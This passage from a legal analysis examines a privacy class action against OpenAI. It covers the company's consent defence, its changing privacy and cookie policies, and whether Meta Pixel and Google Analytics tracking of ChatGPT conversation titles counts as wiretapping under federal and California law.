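OpenAI's main defence is that Couture gave permission. In its first motion to dismiss, in July 2026, it argued that she accepted its privacy policy by creating an account and entering prompts, according to *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026). It repeated the argument in August against her amended complaint. MediaPost quotes the company as arguing that "all of plaintiff's claims are barred" by this consent. Shopifreaks reported that OpenAI also argues that the policy makes no exception for health or budgeting questions. On OpenAI's reading, the policy tells users that prompts on any subject may go to vendors and service providers.

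OpenAI also points to Couture's agreements with other companies. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), it argues that she admits using ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, and that all three disclose their data practices in their terms and privacy policies. This argument could help OpenAI even if the judge finds its own policy too vague, but it wouldn't work against class members who have no Facebook or Google account.

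Consent could defeat all four counts, which is why OpenAI relies on it so heavily. But the defense works only if Couture agreed to the particular disclosure she is suing over, so it depends largely on what OpenAI told its users and when.

### The privacy policy before and after 30 April 2026

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version dated 18 May, allows OpenAI to send prompts to outside companies, but a reader has to combine several passages to see this. Prompts are part of "Content", Content is a kind of personal data, and OpenAI discloses personal data to "vendors, service providers, and marketing partners". A table near the end, written for state privacy laws, more directly lists prompts among the information that OpenAI may disclose to vendors, service providers and affiliates.

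The clause on vendors and partners does not name Meta or Google. It limits service providers to using personal data on OpenAI's instructions and while working for OpenAI, but puts no such limit on "select marketing partners who are not service providers". OpenAI says it shares "limited information" with these partners to promote its products on other companies' sites and measure the results, and that some of them may receive it through cookies and similar technologies. This fairly describes why a company installs Meta Pixel, but few readers would guess that "limited information" could include the topic of a conversation.

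OpenAI added the passage about marketing partners on 30 April 2026, two weeks before Couture sued. AskHoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a repost of a WIRED article from 1 May, prints the old and new wording together. The old list of recipients already included web analytics services and "marketing service providers", but OpenAI promised that everyone on the list would handle personal data on OpenAI's instructions and "only in the course of performing their duties to us". A Korean edition dated 1 April still used the old heading, "Vendors and Service Providers" (OpenAI, 2026).

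Bursor & Fisher took their screenshots from traffic recorded on 28 April, two days before the wording changed. Nearly all the use Couture describes in her original complaint also came before the change.

Google Analytics fits the old wording fairly well, since OpenAI listed web analytics as a type of service. Meta fits less well. If Meta only measured how well OpenAI's ads worked, it might count as a marketing service provider. But Bursor & Fisher allege that Meta also added the data to its own datasets for targeting ads. If they can prove that, the old policy would hurt OpenAI, because it told users that recipients would use the data only to do work for OpenAI.

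OpenAI could answer that it changed the policy to describe an existing practice more clearly. That answer wouldn't help much with earlier users, who can't have agreed to a description they hadn't yet seen.

### Ads inside ChatGPT

OpenAI changed the policy while it was building an advertising business. It shows ads to people on ChatGPT's Free and paid Go plans. On 5 May, five days after the policy change, it launched an Ads Manager for advertisers, as PPC Land noted in its report on the lawsuit.

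The new policy told Free and Go users that OpenAI may receive information from advertisers, such as purchase records, to measure how well ads worked. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* found no such sentence in earlier versions. A later version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, drops the word "may" and says that OpenAI receives this information. It also says that OpenAI collects data about Free and Go users' "ads history and interests".

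This data comes in to OpenAI, whereas Couture alleges that OpenAI sent data out to Meta and Google. The arrival of ads in ChatGPT explains why OpenAI was rewriting this part of its policy at the time, but it doesn't explain the tracking she describes, because a company can use Meta Pixel to advertise its own product on Facebook without showing anyone else's ads.

According to the headline of the reposted WIRED article, OpenAI had also turned on marketing cookies by default for free users. Leaving a default setting alone is much weaker evidence of agreement than clicking "accept", especially if the user never knew the setting existed. OpenAI might still argue that anyone who disliked the setting could turn it off.

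### The cookie policy and the FAQ

OpenAI's cookie policy is more specific about who receives data. In May 2026 it listed Google Analytics and Meta cookies on chatgpt.com, according to p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*. TooLongDidntRead's *Cookie Policy* (2026), a machine-written summary from 16 August, lists marketing cookies from LinkedIn, Google, Reddit, TikTok, Meta and Bing. A copy of OpenAI's *Cookie policy* from 14 November adds Snapchat and Impact.

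The 3 November Vietnamese edition of OpenAI's cookie policy, *Chính sách cookie*, still lists Google's marketing cookies but none from Google Analytics. Its only analytics cookie is OpenAI's own. A list like this doesn't prove that each company's code is running. Meta's cookies are still on it, even though Bekos and colleagues confirmed earlier in the year that OpenAI had removed the trackers they saw on ChatGPT.

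Someone who read the cookie policy in May could therefore have learned that Meta and Google had cookies on ChatGPT. The policy is probably OpenAI's clearest disclosure of the tracking, but it leaves out what Couture objects to. It says the Meta cookies are for "marketing measurement" and doesn't mention conversation titles. The November list also omits c_user and Secure-3PSID, the Facebook and Google account cookies in the screenshots. If the list was equally incomplete in April, even a careful reader wouldn't have known that those two cookies could identify them.

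OpenAI's consumer FAQ is the most awkward text for its defence. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Faces Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Data Sharing* reported that OpenAI promises in the FAQ not to share chat content for marketing or advertising. OpenAI says only that it may share content with trusted service providers, who must keep it confidential and secure.

| OpenAI's text | Who may receive data | Limits on its use |
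|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy before 30 April 2026 | Vendors and service providers, including web analytics and marketing services | Only on OpenAI's instructions and for its work |
| Privacy policy from 30 April 2026 | The same kinds of company, plus marketing partners that are not service providers | Partners get "limited information" to promote OpenAI's products and measure the results |
| Cookie policy, May 2026, as p4sc4l describes it | Google Analytics and Meta, among others | Not reported |
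| Cookie policy, November 2026 | Eight outside companies, including Meta and Google, for marketing | Measuring and supporting OpenAI's marketing |
| Consumer FAQ, as VPNCentral describes it | Trusted service providers | No sharing of chat content for marketing or advertising |

In all these texts, OpenAI tells users that outside companies handle some of their data. The texts conflict only if a conversation's title counts as chat content. In that case, OpenAI broke its promise in the FAQ if it sent titles to Meta for marketing. If titles aren't content, OpenAI kept its promise, but its argument that users knew their prompts might be shared is irrelevant. It would then have to rely on its broader right to share personal data about how people use the service, and a title that summarises a prompt looks more like content than usage data.

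### Would a reasonable user have understood?

The most important precedent is *Calhoun v. Google*, decided in August 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose published decisions bind Judge Huff. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser without turning on sync, the feature that links it to a Google account. In its Chrome notice, Google had told them the browser wouldn't send it their stored personal information unless they turned sync on. They alleged that Google collected their data anyway. Google relied on its general privacy policy, in which it disclosed that it collects data about visits to sites that use its services.

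The trial judge ruled for Google, largely because Google collected the same data whichever browser people used. The appeals court reversed. It held that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user who read Google's disclosures would think they were agreeing to this data collection. A company must show that users agreed to the particular practice or to something substantially the same. Judges should not assume that an ordinary user can understand legal jargon as well as an experienced business lawyer.

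Couture's case also involves a broad policy and a narrower reassurance. OpenAI has its privacy policy and its FAQ, much as Google had its general policy and its Chrome notice. The FAQ is only a help page, and nobody has reported that Couture read it, but the test is about a reasonable user, so it doesn't depend on whether she did. OpenAI will presumably want the judge to consider only the terms and policies that people accept when they sign up.

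OpenAI can find more support in *Smith v. Facebook*, a 2018 decision from the same appeals court. The plaintiffs had looked at pages about cancer and other health topics on hospitals' and charities' websites, and alleged that Facebook collected data about those visits. The court held that they had consented, because Facebook's terms and policies disclosed that it gathered data about its users from other sites and used it for advertising. The court reached this result even though the pages were about health, because visiting a public page reveals little about the visitor's own condition.

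That is close to OpenAI's argument that consent covers every subject, and it is the obvious basis for relying on Facebook's terms. But the decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and Facebook was defending its own data collection under its own terms. A conversation with a chatbot can also be much more personal than a public page. In 2022 Judge William Orrick refused to extend the ruling to Meta Pixel on hospital websites because he found that Meta's general notice did not tell patients it might collect health data from their dealings with their medical providers.

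Couture could argue that ChatGPT users are more like the patients in Orrick's case than like readers of a cancer charity's website. But the only title known so far in Couture's case is about the Super Bowl rather than a medical matter.

OpenAI seems to have a better case on Google Analytics than on Meta Pixel, because it told users that it sent personal data to web analytics services. Its case on Meta Pixel is better after 30 April than before, but even then OpenAI's wording doesn't make it obvious that an advertising company might receive the topic of a conversation along with the user's identity.

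### Does a sign-up screen bind the user?

A policy can't show that someone consented unless the person had a fair chance to see it and did something to accept it. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in February 2025, a company that sold gym classes online wanted to hold a customer to a clause in its terms of use that sent disputes to private arbitration. Its website took customers through several screens with small notices saying that they agreed to the terms by continuing.

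The court asked whether the site had given reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and whether the customer had clearly agreed through an action such as clicking a button. A divided panel decided that the screens failed this test. Under one notice, for instance, customers would agree to the terms by "signing up", but the button was labelled "Continue".

A federal judge in California ruled similarly in a chatbot case in August 2026. A user of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had brought a proposed class action over privacy, and xAI wanted to move it to Texas under a clause in its terms. The judge refused because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

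Both rulings were about where a dispute should be heard, not whether a user had consented to data sharing. They also depended on the design of particular screens, so the Grok ruling doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT's. But OpenAI argues that Couture accepted its policy partly by entering prompts, and the judge in the Grok case looked at the chat screen as well as the sign-up screen. If ChatGPT's notices were as easy to miss as Grok's, OpenAI's argument would be hard to sustain, however clear the policy was.

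OpenAI would like its case to look more like one against Ubisoft, a video game company that also used a tracking pixel. Ubisoft argued that the plaintiffs had agreed at least three times, by responding to a cookie banner, affirmatively accepting Ubisoft's terms and privacy policy when they created accounts, and seeing the terms again when they bought games. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Holds Plaintiffs Consent Defeats Claims Involving Use of Website Pixel* (2025) reports that the court held this consent defeated their claims. Reports on OpenAI's motions mention Couture's account and her prompts, but no banner or checkbox. OpenAI's *How can I change my cookie settings?* tells users that they may be able to choose cookies "depending on your region", so it is unclear whether someone in San Diego could.

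Judges sometimes accept a privacy policy as proof of consent this early in a case. A court did so in a recent suit over food banks' websites, according to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026). Covington & Burling, a law firm that defends companies, publishes the blog and presents the ruling as a lesson for defendants.

The original complaint never mentions OpenAI's terms or privacy policy. That makes the consent argument slightly harder for OpenAI, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss looks mainly at the complaint. OpenAI can ask Huff to take judicial notice of the published policies, but their text alone doesn't show which version Couture saw or how OpenAI presented it to her.

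### People without an account

People who use ChatGPT without an account never go through sign-up, so OpenAI would have to show that they accepted its policy by typing a prompt or making a choice about cookies. The November cookie policy lists a cookie called oai-logged-out-consent-chosen, whose name suggests that OpenAI records such a choice for at least some logged-out visitors. The cookie policy doesn't show what those visitors saw or when OpenAI started asking them.

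Bursor & Fisher do not limit the proposed class to account holders, and they do not say in the original complaint whether Couture had an account, though OpenAI says she created one. Including logged-out users makes the class larger but gives OpenAI a reason to argue that class members don't all have the same claim. Logged-out users may not have much of a claim anyway, since LeakyLM reports that chat titles were seen going to Google only from logged-in free accounts.

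The same research could seriously weaken OpenAI's defence to those account holders' claims, because it found that rejecting cookies made no difference to the tracking. OpenAI would struggle to argue that someone agreed to tracking after clicking to refuse it. However, the test was run from Spain, and nobody has shown that Couture refused anything.

Even if OpenAI cannot show that every user consented, it could also avoid a class action by showing that some did. In *Lewis v. Magnite*, a federal court in California refused to certify a class partly because consent varied from person to person, according to Duane Morris' *Recent Decisions Strengthen Defense Playbook*. The plaintiffs in what appears to be the *Calhoun* litigation also failed to get a class certified. They continued with individual claims, and Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reported that most of these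 survived Google's latest attempt to dismiss them.

### Couture's reply

In the original complaint, Couture's lawyers write that she never consented, but they don't explain why OpenAI's policies fail to establish consent. Press coverage of the two motions doesn't describe any brief she has filed in opposition. Her amended complaint, which she filed after OpenAI first raised consent as a defence, is the closest thing to a published reply.

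According to Shopifreaks, Couture's complaint cites a January report in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, and a June report that 200 million people a month ask it about money. She alleges that OpenAI encourages people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

This helps her explain why a user might expect privacy and be surprised that health questions have no exception. But inviting people to discuss their health is not a promise to keep the discussion from Meta. A report from June 2026 also can't have shaped what she expected when she used ChatGPT in 2025. The FAQ would be better evidence if OpenAI had published the promise by then, because it deals directly with marketing, and *Calhoun* shows why a specific promise can matter more than a general policy.

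### A second suit over privacy promises

In September 2026, two other ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's privacy statements. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

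That suit is about people reading conversations, while Couture's is about code sending titles to advertising companies. OpenAI's privacy policy may protect it better in that suit than in Couture's. A contractor who reviews chats on OpenAI's instructions fits the policy's description of a service provider, and OpenAI also tells users that it monitors content for fraud, illegal activity and misuse. The users could still argue that a reasonable person wouldn't take "service providers" to mean strangers reading their chats.

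## Is this wiretapping under federal law?

OpenAI could defeat the federal claim even if it loses the argument about its privacy policy. The ECPA, the federal wiretap law, normally allows an interception if one party to the communication consents, and OpenAI is a party to every ChatGPT conversation. Couture needs an exception to that rule, and judges disagree about when the exception applies to website tracking. She also has to show that the tracking code intercepted the contents of her messages, and that she can sue OpenAI even though Meta and Google received the data.

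### What counts as an interception

The ECPA applies to anyone who "intentionally intercepts, endeavors to intercept, or procures any other person to intercept" an electronic communication. To intercept a communication means to acquire its contents with a device, while the message is still on its way. (The timing matters even more under California's law.)

A ChatGPT query is plainly an electronic communication, since the definition covers almost any transfer of writing or data over a network. Bursor & Fisher list many alleged devices, including the tracking code, users' browsers, the companies' servers and "the plan" that OpenAI, Meta and Google allegedly carried out. The code could reasonably count as a device, but a plan hardly could.

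The definition of a device excludes equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a case against RingCentral, a phone company that used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the wiretap claim because the AI analysis was essential to the service RingCentral sold. The judge distinguished cases in which a company used intercepted messages for targeted advertising. That distinction would probably stop OpenAI from using the same defence, because ChatGPT can answer a question without sending Meta its topic.

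Intent is less certain. OpenAI installed the code deliberately, but it may not have meant the code to collect conversation topics, because Meta Pixel reports page titles by default. Judge Vince Chhabria faced a similar question when patients sued Google over code on healthcare providers' websites. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part, Motion to Dismiss*, he wrote that their previous complaint had failed mostly because it did not adequately allege that Google was intentionally receiving private health communications that it could connect to identifiable people. He let part of the case continue after the patients added better allegations.

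Couture might find it easier to show intent for the last weeks of the tracking. Saje Lim sued OpenAI over the same practice on 5 May 2026, and Bekos and colleagues still saw a title go to Meta afterwards. OpenAI may have needed some days to learn of the lawsuit and change its website, but after that it could hardly say it didn't know what the Pixel was allegedly collecting.

### Is a conversation's title "contents"?

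The ECPA defines contents as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The leading case on what this means for web traffic is *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2014. When a Facebook user clicked on an ad or the icon of a Zynga game, the browser sent the advertiser or Zynga the user's Facebook ID and the address of the Facebook page they had been viewing.

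The court held that neither counted as contents. It distinguished the message a person means to convey from "record information", such as the sender's name or address, which a system generates when sending the message. But it added that a page address containing someone's search terms could be contents, because it would show what the person had asked for.

Under this ruling, most of the data in Couture's screenshots would not count as contents.

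| Data | Likely to be contents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ID in the c_user cookie | No | The *Zynga* court treated a Facebook ID as record information |
| Hashed email address, Google account cookie | No | They identify the user but reveal nothing about the conversation |
| Address of the conversation's page | Probably not | It identifies the conversation without naming its topic |
| Title of the conversation | Probably, if it is specific | It summarises what the user asked |
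| Full query or answer | Yes | It is the message itself, but the screenshots don't show anyone sending it |

The cookies that link the alleged tracking to individual people therefore don't help Couture on this element. Her federal claim depends on the titles, because a request to Google that carried an account cookie but no title would not, by itself, be an interception.

Couture can point out that the definition covers any information *concerning* the meaning of a message, so her claim does not require Meta to have received her exact words. A title like "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is more like an email subject line or the search terms that the *Zynga* court had in mind than a Facebook ID or the address on an envelope.

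OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT, not the user, writes the title, and a judge might regard an automatic label as record information. Nearly every web page has a title, after all. A newspaper article's title describes what the newspaper published and is the same for every reader.

But a ChatGPT title depends on what a particular user typed, so Couture seems to have the better argument. That argument is weaker for vague titles like "Quick Question," which reveal almost nothing. Some titles might therefore count as contents and others might not, which could cause trouble for a class action because someone might have to sort the titles of millions of users.

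Couture's lawyers could also argue that the title is part of a second communication, from OpenAI to the user, since OpenAI's server sends it to the browser. Then it wouldn't matter whether a summary of the query counts. But the Pixel reads the title after it has arrived, so it's harder to argue that Meta acquired it in transit.

There is some support for treating Pixel data as contents. In *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA "In-Transit" Liability for Common Website Advertising Technology*, Maatman, Donoho and colleagues (2025) describe Judge Chhabria's ruling on data that Meta Pixel collected from an eating disorder clinic's website, and they call that data contents. The clinic still won, on the timing requirement in California's law.

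Couture also has to allege that the code sent titles from her own conversations, and the only example her lawyers give is about football. A recent decision from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, could help her. Maatman, Donoho and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Adtech Class Action On Narrow Grounds*, report that the court revived a suit by customers of Eyemart Express, which sells prescription glasses, over Meta Pixel. The customers' lawyer had created a picture of transmitted data for the complaint, and the trial judge dismissed the suit partly because the picture didn't show the customers' own data.

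The Fifth Circuit reversed on 23 October 2026, holding that the picture was only an example and did not contradict what the customers said about their own purchases. Judge Huff doesn't have to follow that court. Couture's original complaint is also less specific, since she says only that she asked about her health, finances and other private matters.

### OpenAI is a party to every conversation

The federal wiretap law, the ECPA, normally allows a party to a conversation to record it secretly or to let someone else listen. OpenAI's decision to install the code could count as consent for Meta and Google, and so protect them as well as OpenAI.

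Courts have used the rule to dismiss several tracking suits. One was against Sojern, a company whose technology allegedly sent hotel guests' data to third parties. A California federal court held that the hotels' consent was a complete defence, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Hotel Website Wiretapping Suit Based on In-Transit Requirement* (2025). In May 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a federal claim by a self-described privacy "tester" because the website's operator was a party to the communications. The judge let the tester try again, according to Mealey's *Privacy Tester's Data-Sharing Suit Partially Dismissed By California Federal Judge* (2026).

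Couture relies on the crime-tort exception to avoid the rule. A party loses its protection if someone intercepts the communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy. Being on a call doesn't protect a man who records it to blackmail the other person.

The Ninth Circuit explained this purpose requirement in *Sussman v. ABC* (1999). A television reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic company and secretly filmed her co-workers. The court accepted that the filming itself might have violated California privacy law, but it rejected the federal claim because there was no evidence that ABC had filmed to commit a further wrong. Huff must follow that decision, which makes one part of Couture's case difficult because she names CIPA, the California law, among those that OpenAI intended to violate. If the interception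 itself is the CIPA violation, she still needs to identify another wrong that OpenAI intended it to further.

### When is advertising a wrongful purpose?

Bursor & Fisher responds that Meta and Google added the data to profiles of their users. The firm relies on *Brown v. Google*, a 2021 ruling from the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in that case had browsed in private mode and alleged that Google still collected data about their visits to websites that used its services. Google argued that the websites had consented. Judge Lucy Koh let the claim go ahead because connecting the data with existing profiles was "a further use" that could itself violate privacy law.

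Other judges have followed this approach outside healthcare. LexBlog (2026) linked an increase in ECPA suits to this trend. But some judges say a company that tracks people to make money has a commercial purpose, not a wrongful one, and others say the wrong must be separate from the interception. These rulings from federal courts in California show how much they disagree.

| Case | Defendant | Did the exception apply? | Reason |
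|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown v. Google*, 2021 | Google | Yes | Google allegedly added the data to user profiles |
| *Lakes v. Ubisoft*, April 2025 | Owner of a video game website | No | Improving ads and making money were not wrongful purposes |
| *Smith v. Rack Room Shoes*, August 2025 | Shoe retailer | Yes | The retailer had not told visitors that a third party could use their data for its own business |
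| *Semien v. PubMatic* and *Krzyzek v. OpenX*, 27 January 2026 | Advertising technology companies | Yes | Profiling people could invade their privacy, even if the motive was profit |
| *Zocco v. Nelnet*, 29 January 2026 | Student loan company | No | Committing a crime or tort had to be a primary or determining purpose |
| *Garcia v. Truist*, March 2026 | Bank | Yes | The bank allegedly used the tracker to disclose sensitive data, which could invade privacy |

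The table draws mainly on two law firms' surveys, WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) and Fisher Phillips' *Multi-Court Split on Website Tracking Federal Wiretapping Claims Creates Compliance Confusion*. The two January rulings for plaintiffs and the ruling for Nelnet came from the same district within two days. National Law Review's *Cross Site Tracking Survives* (2026) reports that Judge Susan Illston allowed nearly all of the OpenX suit to continue.

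Judges disagree partly about what "purpose" means. As WilmerHale explains, many ask only what the company set out to do. If it set out to disclose someone's data, and the disclosure was a tort, the exception applies even if the company didn't know the disclosure was unlawful. A profit motive doesn't rule this out, since a company can commit a tort to make money.

A smaller group of judges asks whether the company specifically intended to break the law. Inside Class Actions' *Court Clarifies Federal Wiretap Act's Crime-Tort Exception* (2025) describes one such ruling, *Goulart v. Cape Cod Healthcare*, in which patients sued over tracking on a hospital group's website. A Massachusetts judge held that the exception doesn't apply when a company collects browsing data for commercial purposes. Couture would almost certainly lose under this approach, because OpenAI's obvious reason for installing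 advertising code was commercial.

A separate wrong can also be hard to find in website tracking. When the Pixel captures a title and sends it to Meta in one step, some judges see no later act that could be the purpose of the interception. WilmerHale reports that suits do better when plaintiffs describe the disclosure as a distinct act. Bursor & Fisher call the transmission "simultaneous" with the query, which may help them on timing but weakens any claim that the disclosure was separate. The profiles are a better candidate for a separate act, because Meta and Google would have had to build them after receiving the data.

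But OpenAI doesn't build those profiles. Google, PubMatic and OpenX were defending their own alleged use of the data. To apply the same reasoning to OpenAI, Couture has to show that profiling was OpenAI's purpose, or at least that OpenAI set out to make a disclosure that was itself a tort. The rulings against the shoe retailer and the bank support the second argument, since both companies were website owners like OpenAI.

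The shoe case is especially useful to her because the judge relied on the retailer's failure to tell visitors that a third party might use their browsing data for its own commercial purposes. Before 30 April 2026, OpenAI told users that its vendors would use personal data only to do work for OpenAI. If Meta used conversation titles for its own advertising business, then OpenAI, like the retailer, failed to disclose that kind of use.

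Many of the successful claims concern hospitals, where plaintiffs can cite the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal medical privacy law. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and Couture doesn't allege that OpenAI is one of them. She therefore has to rely on invasion of privacy, which requires a judge to find that sending the titles was highly offensive, and a question about the Super Bowl won't meet that standard.

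If Couture gets past the motion to dismiss, OpenAI's internal records could still defeat the claim. Houston Methodist Hospital won a similar case after both sides had gathered evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Hospital Cleared of Wiretap Liability Over Meta Pixel* (2025). Two advertising agencies had told the hospital that Meta Pixel was safe, and the court found that the hospital had not used it intending to violate HIPAA. Evidence that OpenAI also thought the Pixel was harmless would help the company before a judge who requires unlawful intent.

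Two other appeals courts have taken up the dispute. One is the First Circuit in Boston, which heard the *Goulart* appeal on 6 April. The judges questioned the hospital group's lawyer sceptically, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Purpose' Targeted by First Circuit in Wiretapping Oral Argument* (2026).

The second case, *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health*, is before the Seventh Circuit in Chicago. Patients allege that a health system's online portal sent their information to Facebook. The trial judge applied the exception in their favour in February 2025. In March 2026 the judge called the courts "all over the map" and asked the appeals court to settle the question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, wants the court to require a separate unlawful act. Two WilmerHale lawyers represented the Chamber, so the firm is not neutral in this dispute. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed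 a brief in August asking the court to apply the exception. Huff wouldn't have to follow either appeals court, but she could find their reasoning persuasive.

### The Blue Shield ruling

Even if the exception applies, Couture may have sued the wrong company. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed a proposed class action against Blue Shield of California, a health insurer that had put Google Analytics and Meta Pixel on its website. MLex's *Federal Wiretap Act claim against Blue Shield dismissed by US federal judge* (2026) gives two main grounds for the dismissal.

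First, by the plaintiffs' own account, Google and Meta had intercepted the data. Gonzalez Rogers held that the law doesn't let people sue a company merely for procuring, facilitating or aiding someone else's interception. The statute prohibits procuring an interception, but its section on private lawsuits refers only to communications that someone intercepted, disclosed or intentionally used. That section also covered procuring until Congress removed the word in 1986.

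Second, the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that Blue Shield itself unlawfully disclosed or used intercepted communications. Their allegations about targeted advertising were vague and often suggested that Google or Meta had used the data.

The facts against Blue Shield were in some ways worse than those against OpenAI. In an April 2025 notice, the insurer told members that its Google Analytics settings had probably shared their health data with Google's advertising business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Shield of California Sued Over Health Data Leak to Google* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers accepted that disclosing identifiable medical information could be highly offensive. The federal claim against Blue Shield still failed, so more sensitive conversation titles would not by themselves save Couture's federal claim.

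The first ground applies directly to Couture's original complaint. Her lawyers write that OpenAI "aided and assisted" Meta and Google, that the two companies' code started the transmissions, and that Google Analytics "intercepts" hashed email addresses. They also assert that OpenAI itself intercepted the messages using Meta's and Google's technology, but users had sent their queries to OpenAI, so it didn't need to intercept them.

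The second ground is nearly as serious. Bursor & Fisher accuse OpenAI of disclosing and using intercepted communications. Those claims require OpenAI to have known, or had reason to know, that the information came from an unlawful interception, but OpenAI received the queries directly from its users. The lawyers write that the information "is then monetized for targeted advertising purposes" without saying who monetised it. Elsewhere they say the Pixel helps OpenAI advertise to its own users, which helps their case more, but they give no example of OpenAI using a conversation's title this way.

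In March 2026, Judge John Chun of the Western District of Washington reached the same conclusion about procuring. He dismissed a suit over Google Analytics on the appointment website of ZoomCare, a healthcare company, as Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026) reported. He also found that the plaintiff hadn't shown the separate wrongdoing that the crime-tort exception requires, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026).

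Neither ruling binds Huff, and website owners don't always win. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let part of a federal wiretap claim proceed against an online pharmacy accused of helping Meta intercept health information. Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026) reports that the judge rejected consent as a reason to dismiss that part, but it doesn't mention the argument about procuring. Gonzalez Rogers let the Blue Shield plaintiffs amend their complaint. Couture has already amended hers, and her lawyers may have described OpenAI's own role more clearly.

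Who the defendant is can decide the outcome, even before the same judge. A month before the Blue Shield ruling, Gonzalez Rogers let a federal wiretap claim go ahead in *Calhoun v. Google*, as Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) reported. Google was defending its own data collection in that case. Couture could have avoided the procuring problem by suing Meta and Google, as David Noel did in the Perplexity case. But Meta and Google could still have relied on OpenAI's consent, so she would have needed the crime-tort exception against them too.

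## Is this wiretapping under California law?

CIPA, California's wiretap law, removes two obstacles that Couture faces under federal law. It requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, so OpenAI can't give permission on its users' behalf, and Couture doesn't have to prove that the company was trying to commit some further wrong. It also expressly covers anyone who helps someone else eavesdrop. Her section 631 claim is weakest on timing, because she has to show that Meta and Google read users' messages in transit, and a title that ChatGPT writes after receiving a query is poor evidence of that.

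### Why a telephone law applies to websites

California passed CIPA in 1967 to stop people from tapping phones and eavesdropping on private conversations. Legislators worried about "new devices and techniques" for listening in, and they wrote parts of the act in general terms. Section 631, for example, covers "any message, report, or communication" that passes over "any wire, line, or cable", which fits a web page about as well as a phone call.

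The California Supreme Court has told judges to interpret CIPA in the way that better protects privacy, according to *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to limit the law. The committee also cites a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision that section 631(a) applies to internet communications. Bursor & Fisher cite a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision that revived CIPA claims over Facebook's collection of people's browsing histories.

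CIPA's fixed damages help explain why plaintiffs use such an old law so often. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the number of lawsuits had grown from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later. The group has an interest in making the problem look large. Most recent website-tracking suits also rely on section 638.51, which restricts pen registers. Couture did not use that section in her original complaint. A traditional pen register records which numbers a phone dials, but not what people say.

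Some judges think courts have applied CIPA too broadly. In a 2025 case against the shoe company Converse, Judge Bybee of the Ninth Circuit pointed out that legislators had updated CIPA for cellular and cordless phones but had never updated section 631(a) for the internet. "It is not our job to do it for them," he wrote. He was discussing a different clause from the ones Couture needs. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California went further in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), calling CIPA's language "a total mess" and asking the legislature to start again.

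### The four clauses of section 631(a)

Section 631(a) sets out four ways to break the law. Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California went through them in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

| Clause | What it forbids | Role in Couture's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping | Intentionally tapping a telegraph or telephone line, or connecting to one without authority | Probably none, because judges generally limit it to telephones |
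| Reading | Wilfully reading a message's contents in transit, or trying to read or learn them, without everyone's consent | What Meta and Google allegedly did |
| Using | Using or passing on information obtained by tapping or reading | Fails unless Meta or Google also broke the reading clause |
| Aiding | Helping, employing or conspiring with someone to do any of these things | What OpenAI allegedly did |

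To win on count II, Couture therefore has to show that Meta or Google broke the reading clause and that OpenAI helped. She can't easily accuse OpenAI itself of breaking that clause, because users sent their queries to OpenAI.

Two telephone cases show the difference between recording your own call and having a third person secretly listen in. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man secretly recorded his own phone call, and a California appeals court held that he had not broken section 631 because the other person knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen secretly to a call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court let the ex-husband's claim against the listener go ahead.

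Like the ex-wife, OpenAI allegedly took part in the conversation and let somebody else listen. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that some courts have used the aiding clause to hold participants liable for this. Couture can also use the clause to answer the Blue Shield ruling, which rejected private claims for aiding under the federal law.

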